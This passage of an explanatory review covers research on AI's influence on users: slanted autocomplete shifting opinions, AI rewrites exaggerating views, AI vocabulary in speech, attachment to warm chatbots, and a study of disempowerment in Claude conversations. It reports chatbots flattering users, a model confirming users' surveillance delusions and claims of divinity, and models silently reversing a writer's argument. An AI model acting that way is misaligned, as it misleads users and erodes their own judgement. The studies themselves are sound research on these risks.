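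Luettgau and colleagues found no sign of widespread harm either. Between 6% and 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the rates were similar in every group. A filter checked each reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful before participants saw it. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Because the study used single, filtered conversations with members of the general public, it provides little evidence about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot every night.

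### Suggestions that finish the writer's sentence

People can recognise advice and decide whether to take it, but a writing assistant's influence is harder to notice because the assistant suggests the next words of the user's own sentence. Suppose Marcus is writing to his daughter's school about exams. He types "Exams are" and pauses, and the assistant suggests "the fairest way to compare pupils from different backgrounds" in grey text. He can accept the suggestion with one key or type something else, but he has probably read it by then. If he accepts it, he will be making an argument he may never have considered.

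Psychologists have several explanations for why this might change Marcus's opinion as well as his letter. He may find the argument convincing. People also partly infer what they think from what they have said or done, so he may conclude from his own letter that he supports exams. He may change his view because it feels uncomfortable to have written something he disagrees with. Or the suggestions may keep him thinking about arguments for exams, while the arguments against never occur to him.

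*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to demonstrate such an effect on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others used an assistant, built on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. These participants were split into two groups, and hidden instructions made the assistant suggest arguments that social media is good to one group and arguments that it is bad to the other.

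Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Some of the effect came from convenience, since it was largest among people who finished quickly. But the assistant also clearly affected people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

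The assistant also changed what people said they believed. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The difference in people's writing appeared from the first sentence. If the assistant's arguments had been gradually persuading them, their writing should have moved towards its view as they went on. Few people noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% did.

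Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments, published in Science Advances in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Another group, who read the AI's arguments as a list and then wrote without suggestions, shifted less. New information therefore cannot explain the whole shift, and writing alongside the suggestions seems to add to it.

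About 30% of participants with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions also shifted. Jakesch and colleagues had earlier found that people who disagree with an assistant accept fewer of its suggestions. Those who accepted nothing were therefore probably more opposed to the tests than average at the start, which makes their shift more striking.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. People with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's views did not change.

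Warning participants that the assistant was biased, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their views. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones have helped against misinformation. Her colleague Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. A general warning may not help someone who then judges each suggestion and finds it sensible. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each biased suggestion would work better, but her team has not yet tested this.

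Half a point on a five-point scale is an eighth of its length, equivalent to 12.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the largest experiments, openly persuasive chatbots moved British adults by 9.4 points on average. The topics, participants and questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the effect of slanted suggestions is clearly not trivial compared with that of open argument. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the effect of slanted suggestions may also fade just as quickly.

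In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately made the assistant favour one side. The results show how a slanted assistant can affect its users, and they would presumably also apply if a company had introduced the slant by accident. The experiments did not measure how slanted the assistants in ordinary email programs are. If an assistant mostly continues whatever view the writer has already expressed, it may strengthen opinions without moving the public in any one direction.

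### Writing that sounds more alike

An assistant with no political slant could still make its users' writing more similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several earlier studies that found this in argumentative essays, short stories and lists of ideas. In Doshi and Hauser's short-story experiment, ideas from a language model improved individual stories but made them more like one another.

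In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their views on political issues such as immigration and climate policy. A chatbot then produced a version of each paragraph from the writer's rating of the issue, their notes or their finished text. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually very slightly. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. Laziness is unlikely to explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraphs.

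Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 22 of 29 measures, such as how confident the writer seemed, the AI paragraphs were more alike than the human ones, partly because the AI changed weak writing most. Writers who had sounded unusually unsure gained 18.3 points for confidence on a 100-point scale, while those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6. This could help people who have sound opinions but struggle to express them.

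But the AI also made people's political views seem 4.5 points more extreme, which most writers said they would not want. Warning them about such changes had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred the AI's version. Röttger and colleagues roughly halved the exaggeration by generating several drafts and automatically picking the one closest to the writer's own stance. However, the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text then fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, so a company that wants people to like its writing assistant has little reason to use this method.

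AI can also make opinions seem milder. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Essays by people who had the chatbot write much of the text were similar in meaning, and the share that took no side was 69% higher than among people without AI. Essays by light users resembled those written without AI. However, participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, and those with no firm view about money may have been more inclined to have it write the essay. They would have written a neutral one anyway.

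A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, and had three AI models revise the first drafts using the same expert comments the students had received. The students had made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that all pushed the essays the same way, even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for these cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. A model asked to fix the grammar reversed this, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

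Not every study finds that AI makes writing more alike. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) detected AI text in students' essays but found no increase in how similar the essays were. The students wrote from supplied reading material, and their essays already resembled it closely, which may have left little room for AI to make them more alike. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), a small experiment with 47 people, seeing an AI suggestion moved participants' wording closer to it, but any change in overall meaning was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect on wording came mainly from a task in which the AI supplied a complete answer. AI's effect on similarity probably depends on how much of the text it writes.

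The student experiment also tested whether the effect lasts. When the same students wrote without AI a week later, the traces of AI text had disappeared, so they had apparently not adopted the chatbot's wording.

### AI's favourite words in human speech

Speech is a better test than writing of whether people absorb AI's vocabulary, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. Some of the early evidence is weaker, because speakers can still read from a script. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of AI, such as "significant", had become more common in talks at machine-learning conferences, but the speakers may have prepared those talks with ChatGPT.

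Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore studied unscripted podcasts about science and technology. They compared about 11 million words from before 2022 with a similar number from after 2022, taking equal numbers of episodes from each show. Of 20 words that AI models overuse, 14 became more common, though only five of these increases were statistically significant. Overall, use of the 20 words rose, while use of a comparison set of their synonyms barely changed. If people had just begun to speak more formally or talk more about research, the synonyms should have become more common too.

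The evidence for individual words is weaker. "Delve" rose by 47%, but it appeared roughly 30 times before and 50 times after, so the rise could be chance. Two of the five clear increases were "align" and "surpass", which guests on technology podcasts may now say more often because they are discussing how to align AI with human values or whether it will surpass people. The mix of shows also changed, with Lex Fridman's supplying about a fifth of the words in the earlier period and nearly a third in the later one. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall rise.

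Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) went much further towards answering that question in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They have since extended the study to podcasts up to April 2026. They asked GPT models to polish thousands of texts from before ChatGPT's release, and gave a high "GPT score" to words that appeared much more often in the polished versions than in the originals. They then searched 824,634 podcast episodes screened with software that recognises spontaneous speech.

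Yakura and colleagues also estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used a weighted average of other words, which GPT models neither favour nor avoid, that had closely followed the use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This average is called a synthetic control. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes than the synthetic control predicted.

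Among the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 became more common and eight less common. The researchers also repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out then, and found no comparable rise, so a long-running trend is an unlikely explanation. There is also no other obvious reason for people to start using "meticulous" and "boast" more often at that time.

The method still has weaknesses. Yakura and colleagues do not know which speakers used ChatGPT, so they cannot compare users with non-users. A host might have picked up "delve" from a colleague or a news article. ChatGPT could also have affected the comparison words. Many people now use other companies' models, which makes later changes harder to attribute to ChatGPT. The effect varied by subject. In a sample covering all kinds of podcast, use of "delve" was only 9% above the predicted level, and in sports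 podcasts it was 7% below.

The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. By then, "delve" had become known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Some speakers may have avoided it so as not to sound like a chatbot. "Showcase", "boast" and "meticulous" attracted less attention and have stayed more common.

An experiment by the same researchers shows how such words could spread. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used particular words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers randomly assigned the word each person saw,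 so ordinary language change cannot explain the result.

The experiment tested people only in the first few minutes after a conversation. People also copy words from human partners to a similar degree. But a popular chatbot repeats the words it uses most to all its users, so it could spread a word like "mug" to far more people than a friend could.

### From wording to behaviour

Advice is the most likely of these routes to change what users do, though the evidence is self-reported. Slanted suggestions have changed what people write and how they answer a survey soon afterwards, but the experiments did not track how anyone voted. The studies of speech show only a change in vocabulary. Bruce Schneier and Ada Palmer argue in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, published on Schneier on Security, that AI's language could also make people curter with one another and more confident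 in their first impulses. They may be right, but a rise in the use of "meticulous" is not evidence of either effect.

AI's wording can affect what other people do. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20p each and let them pass some of it to the writer of a paragraph. Readers knew that the writer would receive three times that amount and could send some back. They passed on about 1.6p more when AI had written the paragraph. In another experiment, AI paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human ones. Both effects were larger when the AI had done more to change how the writer came across. When it had changed little, its paragraphs were not clearly more persuasive. The effects are small, but they occurred without anyone asking the AI to win trust or change minds.

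The stakes are higher in peer review, where scores help decide which research a conference accepts. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference had forbidden reviewers to generate their reviews with AI, but detection software classed 21% of all reviews as AI-generated. Among papers that had one review by a human and one by AI, the AI reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and focused less on whether the research was clear and important. Reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may be more lenient anyway, so the AI may not account for the whole difference.

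## How do people become dependent on an AI?

People usually want the things they like, but they can also want something without liking it. Liking is the pleasure of an experience, while wanting is the drive to seek it out or keep it going. A man may enjoy a slot machine for a few months and find it dull a year later, yet still struggle to walk past the arcade. Terry Robinson, Kent Berridge and other psychologists who study addiction explain such cases by treating liking and wanting as separate processes.

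The distinction between wanting something and enjoying it helps to tell dependence from enthusiasm. Suppose Elena talks to a chatbot every night after her divorce. If she enjoys the conversations and feels better for them, wanting more of them is no worse than being fond of long phone calls. If they now bore her and no longer help, but she still gets restless when the app is down, she has become dependent on the chatbot. Her usage record could look the same in both cases, so researchers have to ask about pleasure, longing and well-being separately, and more than once.

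### Setting a chatbot's warmth like a dose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how a chatbot's friendliness affects people over time, using a sample of 3,534 British adults. To do this, they needed chatbots that differed in friendliness by known amounts and in little else.

They used a steering vector. A language model internally represents the text it reads and writes as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the model's own to push its replies in a chosen direction. If *h* is the model's internal activity at one layer and *v* is the steering vector, the altered activity is *h* + λ*v*, where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the push.

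Kirk and colleagues found *v* by training on thousands of messages, each paired with a warm reply and a cold one. They applied it to Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, expressed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was formal and distant, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The experiment used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be warm, because participants could have undone an instruction by asking the model to talk differently. In tests, such requests shifted instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, but shifted strongly steered ones by less than a quarter of a point. Steering toward warmth also raised the model's score for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) from 37% to 89%, over a slightly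 wider range of settings than the main experiment used. People with a warm chatbot therefore probably had one that agreed with them more, too.

In the main experiment, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a subject (their own emotional life or British policy) and a chatbot, which varied in how warm it was and whether it remembered earlier conversations. Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation and answered questions about attachment each Friday. The other 1,506 people had one conversation and completed a survey roughly a month later.

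People never found warm chatbots more helpful than cold ones, but after the first conversation they rated them 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to four points. Engagement ratings had fallen by 0.17 points per conversation for warm chatbots and risen by 0.19 for cold ones, so people were tiring of the warm chatbots and getting used to the cold ones.

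Attachment increased instead. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week. This measure, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, was six points higher with warm chatbots. It also rose by about two points a week across all the groups, and slightly faster with warm chatbots. Yet participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went by, and this decline was also steeper with warm chatbots. Human friends can also grow more attached as their early excitement fades, but they come to know each other in the process.

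At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that they would shut the chatbot down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Although this took time and earned no extra money, 44% accepted. Participants' odds of accepting were about twice those of people in another study who had talked to a chatbot only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. Warmth had a less consistent effect on goodbyes, which were most common with moderately warm chatbots but also fairly common with the coldest one. Users of the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse about it afterwards.

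Appeal, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5, and the warmest setting put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 existing models on the same scale and found that the typical 2025 model scored about 0.28 and that models had been getting warmer each year. Ordinary chatbots may therefore be approaching the level of warmth that people find hardest to give up.

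The warm chatbots lifted mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no clear difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, or to one of loneliness and social connection. People who had spent the month discussing their emotions had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotion group was no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, whereas the policy group had improved. People who discussed their emotions may therefore have missed a benefit they could have had from other conversations, rather than being directly harmed.

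### One extra case for every 23 people

Averages can hide people who react in opposite ways, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking for the chatbot rose or fell over the month. They did the same for separation distress, their measure of wanting.

| | Wanted the AI more over time | Wanted the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the AI more over time | 45.2% | 13.8% |
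| Liked the AI less over time | 23.0% | 18.1% |

For most people, liking the AI and wanting it rose or fell together. But 23.0% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependence may be forming. They estimate one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who talk to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed group and the comparison group, so a value of 23 means a difference of 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Calculated from the published results, the rates of the pattern were roughly 25% among people with warm chatbots and 21% among people with cold ones. Out of 230 people, about 58 would show the pattern if they used a warm chatbot and about 48 if they used a cold one. The warmth accounts for the ten extra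 cases, or one for every 23 people.

The figure of one in 23 refers to extra cases, not to everyone who becomes dependent, and it doesn't mean that warmth caused all 58 cases. The effect was larger when the researchers compared people who discussed their emotions with a warm chatbot to people who discussed policy with a cold one. The rates of dependence were around 27% and 18%, or an estimated one extra case for every 11 people. The first group more closely matches how people use companion apps.

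Because 21% of people showed the pattern even with a chatbot built to be distant, the pattern probably does not always mean dependence. The method counts only whether each measure went up or down, so somebody whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point counts the same as somebody who became miserable. The study measured wanting with a single question, asked four times. Much of the average increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. A person can be sorry that something pleasant is ending without craving it, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study.

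The experiment also fixed how much everyone used the AI. Participants earned bonuses for completing each week, so their attendance is weak evidence of whether they would have come back unpaid, or stayed up late to do so. The results do show that a warm manner makes people more attached to a chatbot without making them measurably better off, and that they stay attached even as they enjoy it somewhat less. This resembles the separation of wanting from liking in addiction, but is far milder.

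### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Records of ordinary use show what people do when they can talk to an AI for as long as they like. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) drew on such records through a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Software searched more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional signs, such as loneliness, pet names and requests for comfort, and no person read them. The researchers concentrated on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud, comparing a random sample of these users with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

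Even among about 6,000 power users of ChatGPT, most rarely showed any given sign of emotional use, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs were concentrated in roughly a tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Over three months, most users' rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. Heavy use does not usually seem to lead to emotional use, but for some people it may. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as a bereavement, had caused these increases.

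The same team ran a four-week trial. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to type, talk to an emotionally expressive voice or talk to a more reserved one, and to receive personal topics, practical topics or no topic. Participants could use the account as much as they wanted beyond the five minutes.

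On average, participants finished the month less lonely but socialising less. No group went without ChatGPT, so neither change can be confidently attributed to it. The people who used it longest were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and more problematic use, meaning use that feels compulsive or causes trouble. Most participants used ChatGPT little more than the study required, and the bad results were concentrated among the heaviest users.

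Long hours with a chatbot may make people dependent, or dependent people may talk to it for longer. These results fit both explanations equally well, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone who is lonely in the first week has more reason to keep talking until the fourth. The trial randomised the voice and the topic, so it is better evidence about their effects than about the effects of time spent talking.

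For a given amount of use, people who talked to a chatbot with either an expressive or a reserved voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people who typed. The researchers had expected a realistic voice to draw people into emotional use. The advantage weakened among people who used the reserved voice for longer, who socialised less and reported more problematic use. People given personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. A daily prompt about a treasured memory may be a healthier use of a chatbot than an open invitation to talk. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common combination was the expressive voice with no set topic.

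### How common emotional reliance is

Many more people turn to AI for comfort than depend on it. Kirk and colleagues surveyed their 2,028 participants before the study and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and another 4% daily. Most had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and few had used apps sold as companions, so a company cannot assume that people will not use its product in these ways just because it did not design the product for them.

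American figures are lower, perhaps partly because the questions differ. According to surveys cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among teenagers, 12% use them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

In their own study, Nguyen and colleagues looked for overreliance in users' conversations. They defined it as emotional reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. They listed 14 behaviours that might indicate it, and coders searched for these in 114 conversation histories donated by 110 users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. The researchers excluded histories that consisted only of storytelling, because a character's despair may not be the user's.

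At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but some of them are very mild. The behaviour found in the most histories was treating the AI as a real companion, for example by asking about its life. The behaviour that occurred most often was users telling the AI about their own lives. Emotional dependence on the AI for comfort appeared in 16 histories, or 14%. Only five contained a statement that the user had no need to talk to anyone else, and coders found one instance of a user compulsively returning to the AI. Transcripts are a poor source of evidence for compulsive return, because they show what people type and not how often they pick up their phones.

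The behaviours occurred in 9.8% of users' messages, and five histories supplied about 60% of those messages. Nguyen and colleagues recorded harm separately, counting it only if the conversation linked it to the AI. They found harm in 10.5% of histories, mostly anger, sadness or distress, and in one case a divorce. Overreliance often appeared alongside harm but did not always lead to it. People who donate their conversations to science may differ from those who keep them private, so these percentages may not hold for companion users in general.

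In both OpenAI's trial and the donated histories, a small number of people account for most of the worrying behaviour. An average across all users could therefore make a chatbot look harmless even if a few of them were in serious trouble.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

People's reactions to losing a product are a rough measure of how much they want it, and OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o twice, though not as a test. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o, whose flattering update it had rolled back that April, with GPT-5. After an outcry, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

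Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the first withdrawal. More than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT 4o model users mourn loss of their romantic companion*. After the second withdrawal, TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* quoted users who wrote about AI friends being "erased". One woman told the BBC that she had cried over the death of her AI husband, Barry.

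It is hard to know how many people felt this way, because posts on X come from the people with the strongest feelings. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, and only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by then, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. Most of them did not sign, and presumably few of those who did considered themselves married to it.

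Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 Chinese users for *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, 35 of whom described their AI as a romantic partner. Thirty-three reported distress or other negative feelings about the AI becoming unavailable or losing its memory of them, and some compared this to grief. The researchers had selected people with emotional ties to an AI, so the result doesn't show how common this reaction is among chatbot users. They also asked how participants would feel if their whole chat history vanished, so some of the 33 may have been describing an imagined loss.

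Grief doesn't prove dependence either. People mourn good friends, and a writer may resent losing a tool that suited her. The reaction would point to dependence if the model had stopped helping these users or if they could not cope without it, but petitions and posts can't show whether either was true. The episode does show that a company can hurt many people by changing a product, which leaves it with an awkward choice if the product is also harming some of them. Small notes that OpenAI was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o.

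The attachment may also depend less on the particular model than people feel it does. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of AI companions talk once a week to a plain chatbot with no designed personality. They saw it quite differently from their own companion at first, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. Answering the same questionnaire every week might explain some of this, but the result suggests that much of the relationship comes from the user, who could rebuild it with another model. That could help someone grieving over GPT-4o, but it could also make it harder for someone to stop using AI companions.

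### Handing over judgement

People can come to depend on an AI for both decisions and comfort, and the two are connected. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice. A warm manner raised reliance by 2.7 points. Talking about emotional matters instead of policy raised it by 8.6 points, and this gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The topic of conversation seems to affect reliance more than the chatbot's friendliness does.

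*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how this can disempower people. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. An AI disempowers someone if it moves them towards any of these conditions. Suppose a developer wants to clear a forest and asks local people for their views. A chatbot might falsely tell a resident that the site is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, although she cares more about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, and she might submit it because she is busy.

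Under this definition, not every kind of reliance is a problem. Patients, for example, are often wise to defer to doctors. Losing a skill doesn't count either, unless the person needs it to see clearly, judge for themselves or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give an example of a loss that doesn't count: someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

A conversation rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

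- Reality distortion: the AI confirms false or doubtful beliefs, or presents guesses as facts.
- Value judgement distortion: the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values, such as how to end a relationship.

They applied these categories to 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

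Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. These rates are per conversation, not per person, so a few users might account for most of the cases, or a much larger share of people might have one such conversation over a year.

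The potential for some kind of distortion varied widely by subject. It was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An overall average therefore understates the risk for someone asking about a marriage.

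Usually a user brought a suspicion or a hope, the AI agreed emphatically, and the user built on the agreement. The AI seldom began these exchanges by inventing something. In some of the worst conversations, people who believed they were under surveillance offered a technical glitch or a colleague's remark as evidence, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it endorsed people's claims to be prophets or divine beings. These conversations tended to escalate. Conversations about values and actions were steadier, and users kept coming back for verdicts or instructions.

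Users most often handed over actions to the AI in their relationships. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, the AI would write each romantic message in full, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending it. Users often accepted the text unchanged and came back with the other person's reply. The partner was in effect corresponding with a chatbot without having agreed to it.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for authority projection, in which people place the AI's judgement above their own. Most often, people treated the AI as an expert or mentor, which can be reasonable. In severe cases, they called it "Master" or something similar, asked its permission for everyday choices and said that it knew better than they did. Conversations with stronger authority projection more often showed both potential for disempowerment and signs that it had occurred. The same was broadly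 true of emotional attachment, dependence on the AI for daily functioning, and vulnerability, meaning that the person was in serious distress. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300, so the people most open to influence are not especially rare among Claude's users.

### Regret and approval

In 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values. Some users came back to say what they had done. Typically, the user had sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

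Signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them were more common, at 0.048%, or about one in 2,100. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the false beliefs. The researchers found no clear case in this sample of someone adopting values that were not their own, but such a case would be hard to recognize in a transcript because a person whose values had shifted would probably defend the new ones. The true rates are likely higher, since many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

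To see whether users disliked conversations that put them at risk, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Users' approval of a conversation with an AI depended on whether they had noticed a problem. Approval fell well below average when users had acted on an AI's script or moral verdict and the conversation showed signs of harm, often regret. It stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. Someone who sends an embarrassing message learns of the mistake within hours, but someone who now believes that the neighbours are spying on them may feel grateful for the AI's support when nobody else takes the belief seriously. A company can therefore use ratings to detect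 actions that users regret, but the same ratings can make conversations that led to false beliefs look successful.

The ratings do not prove that people like being disempowered. They apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A person who asks for a breakup message may just be pleased to have it written. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users. In this rated sample, the share of conversations with signs of disempowerment, or conditions that favour it, rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

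Another weakness of the study is that Anthropic makes Claude and employs the two lead researchers. It also controlled the data and used its own models to grade the conversations. In a check against human graders, more than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of the human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Outsiders can't read the conversations to check the grades, though the researchers have published their grading instructions so that other companies can repeat the work. Deliberate exaggeration seems unlikely, because the findings reflect badly on Anthropic's own product. But the grading model might well rate a faulty conversation as reasonable because a similar model wrote the replies.

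The study also doesn't compare what people did with what they would have done without the AI. Someone who asks Claude to write a message to an ex-husband might otherwise have sent something worse, or asked an opinionated friend with poor judgement. The study counts conversations in which an AI could lead people away from their own judgement, and finds some in which it apparently did, but it cannot show whether people who use chatbots make worse decisions overall.

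### Whom companions help

Some studies find that AI companions relieve loneliness, at least for certain people. ICT&Health's *Social chatbots can alleviate loneliness and social anxiety* reports that researchers at UNIST, a South Korean university, found that social chatbots eased both. People who have difficulty with face-to-face contact appeared to get more help with managing their emotions. Without a chatbot, they may have nobody to talk to, at least at first, whereas a sociable person who spends an hour with one might be giving up an hour with friends.

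This is compatible with Kirk and colleagues finding no benefit. They recruited a cross-section of British adults, most of whom had no great need for company from an AI, and an average over that group could easily miss a benefit to a few. In OpenAI's trial, among participants who began with high emotional dependence or problematic use, those given the expressive voice improved more on both measures than those who typed. This suggests that a warm chatbot may help some of the people who seem most at risk from it.

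Companion chatbots do not necessarily put people off human company either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ clearly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. But after one week, and again after two, the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others. The conversations may have encouraged them or reminded them of what they were missing.

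*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later analysis of the four-week ChatGPT trial, concludes that emotional support from an AI works better only for people who have chosen it. Trials that assign people to a chatbot could therefore understate how much it helps someone who seeks one out at a bad time. The same analysis finds that receiving such support shifts people's preferences even if they did not choose it. A lonely person who feels better after trying a companion has a good reason to return, but the preferences of someone who gained nothing from it may change too.

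## Does relying on AI weaken people's own abilities?

A person can become dependent on an AI without feeling attached to it if they can no longer do the work themselves. People who worry about this usually mix up three effects. An AI may let someone do a task with less effort, keep them from learning how to do it, or cause them to lose a skill they already had.

Suppose Yusuf has moved to Berlin and asks a chatbot to translate a letter from his landlord. This saves him some effort, as he intended. If he is taking a German course, he also misses a bit of practice and may learn less. If he spoke good German when he arrived but can't follow a phone call after two years of machine translation, he has lost a skill.

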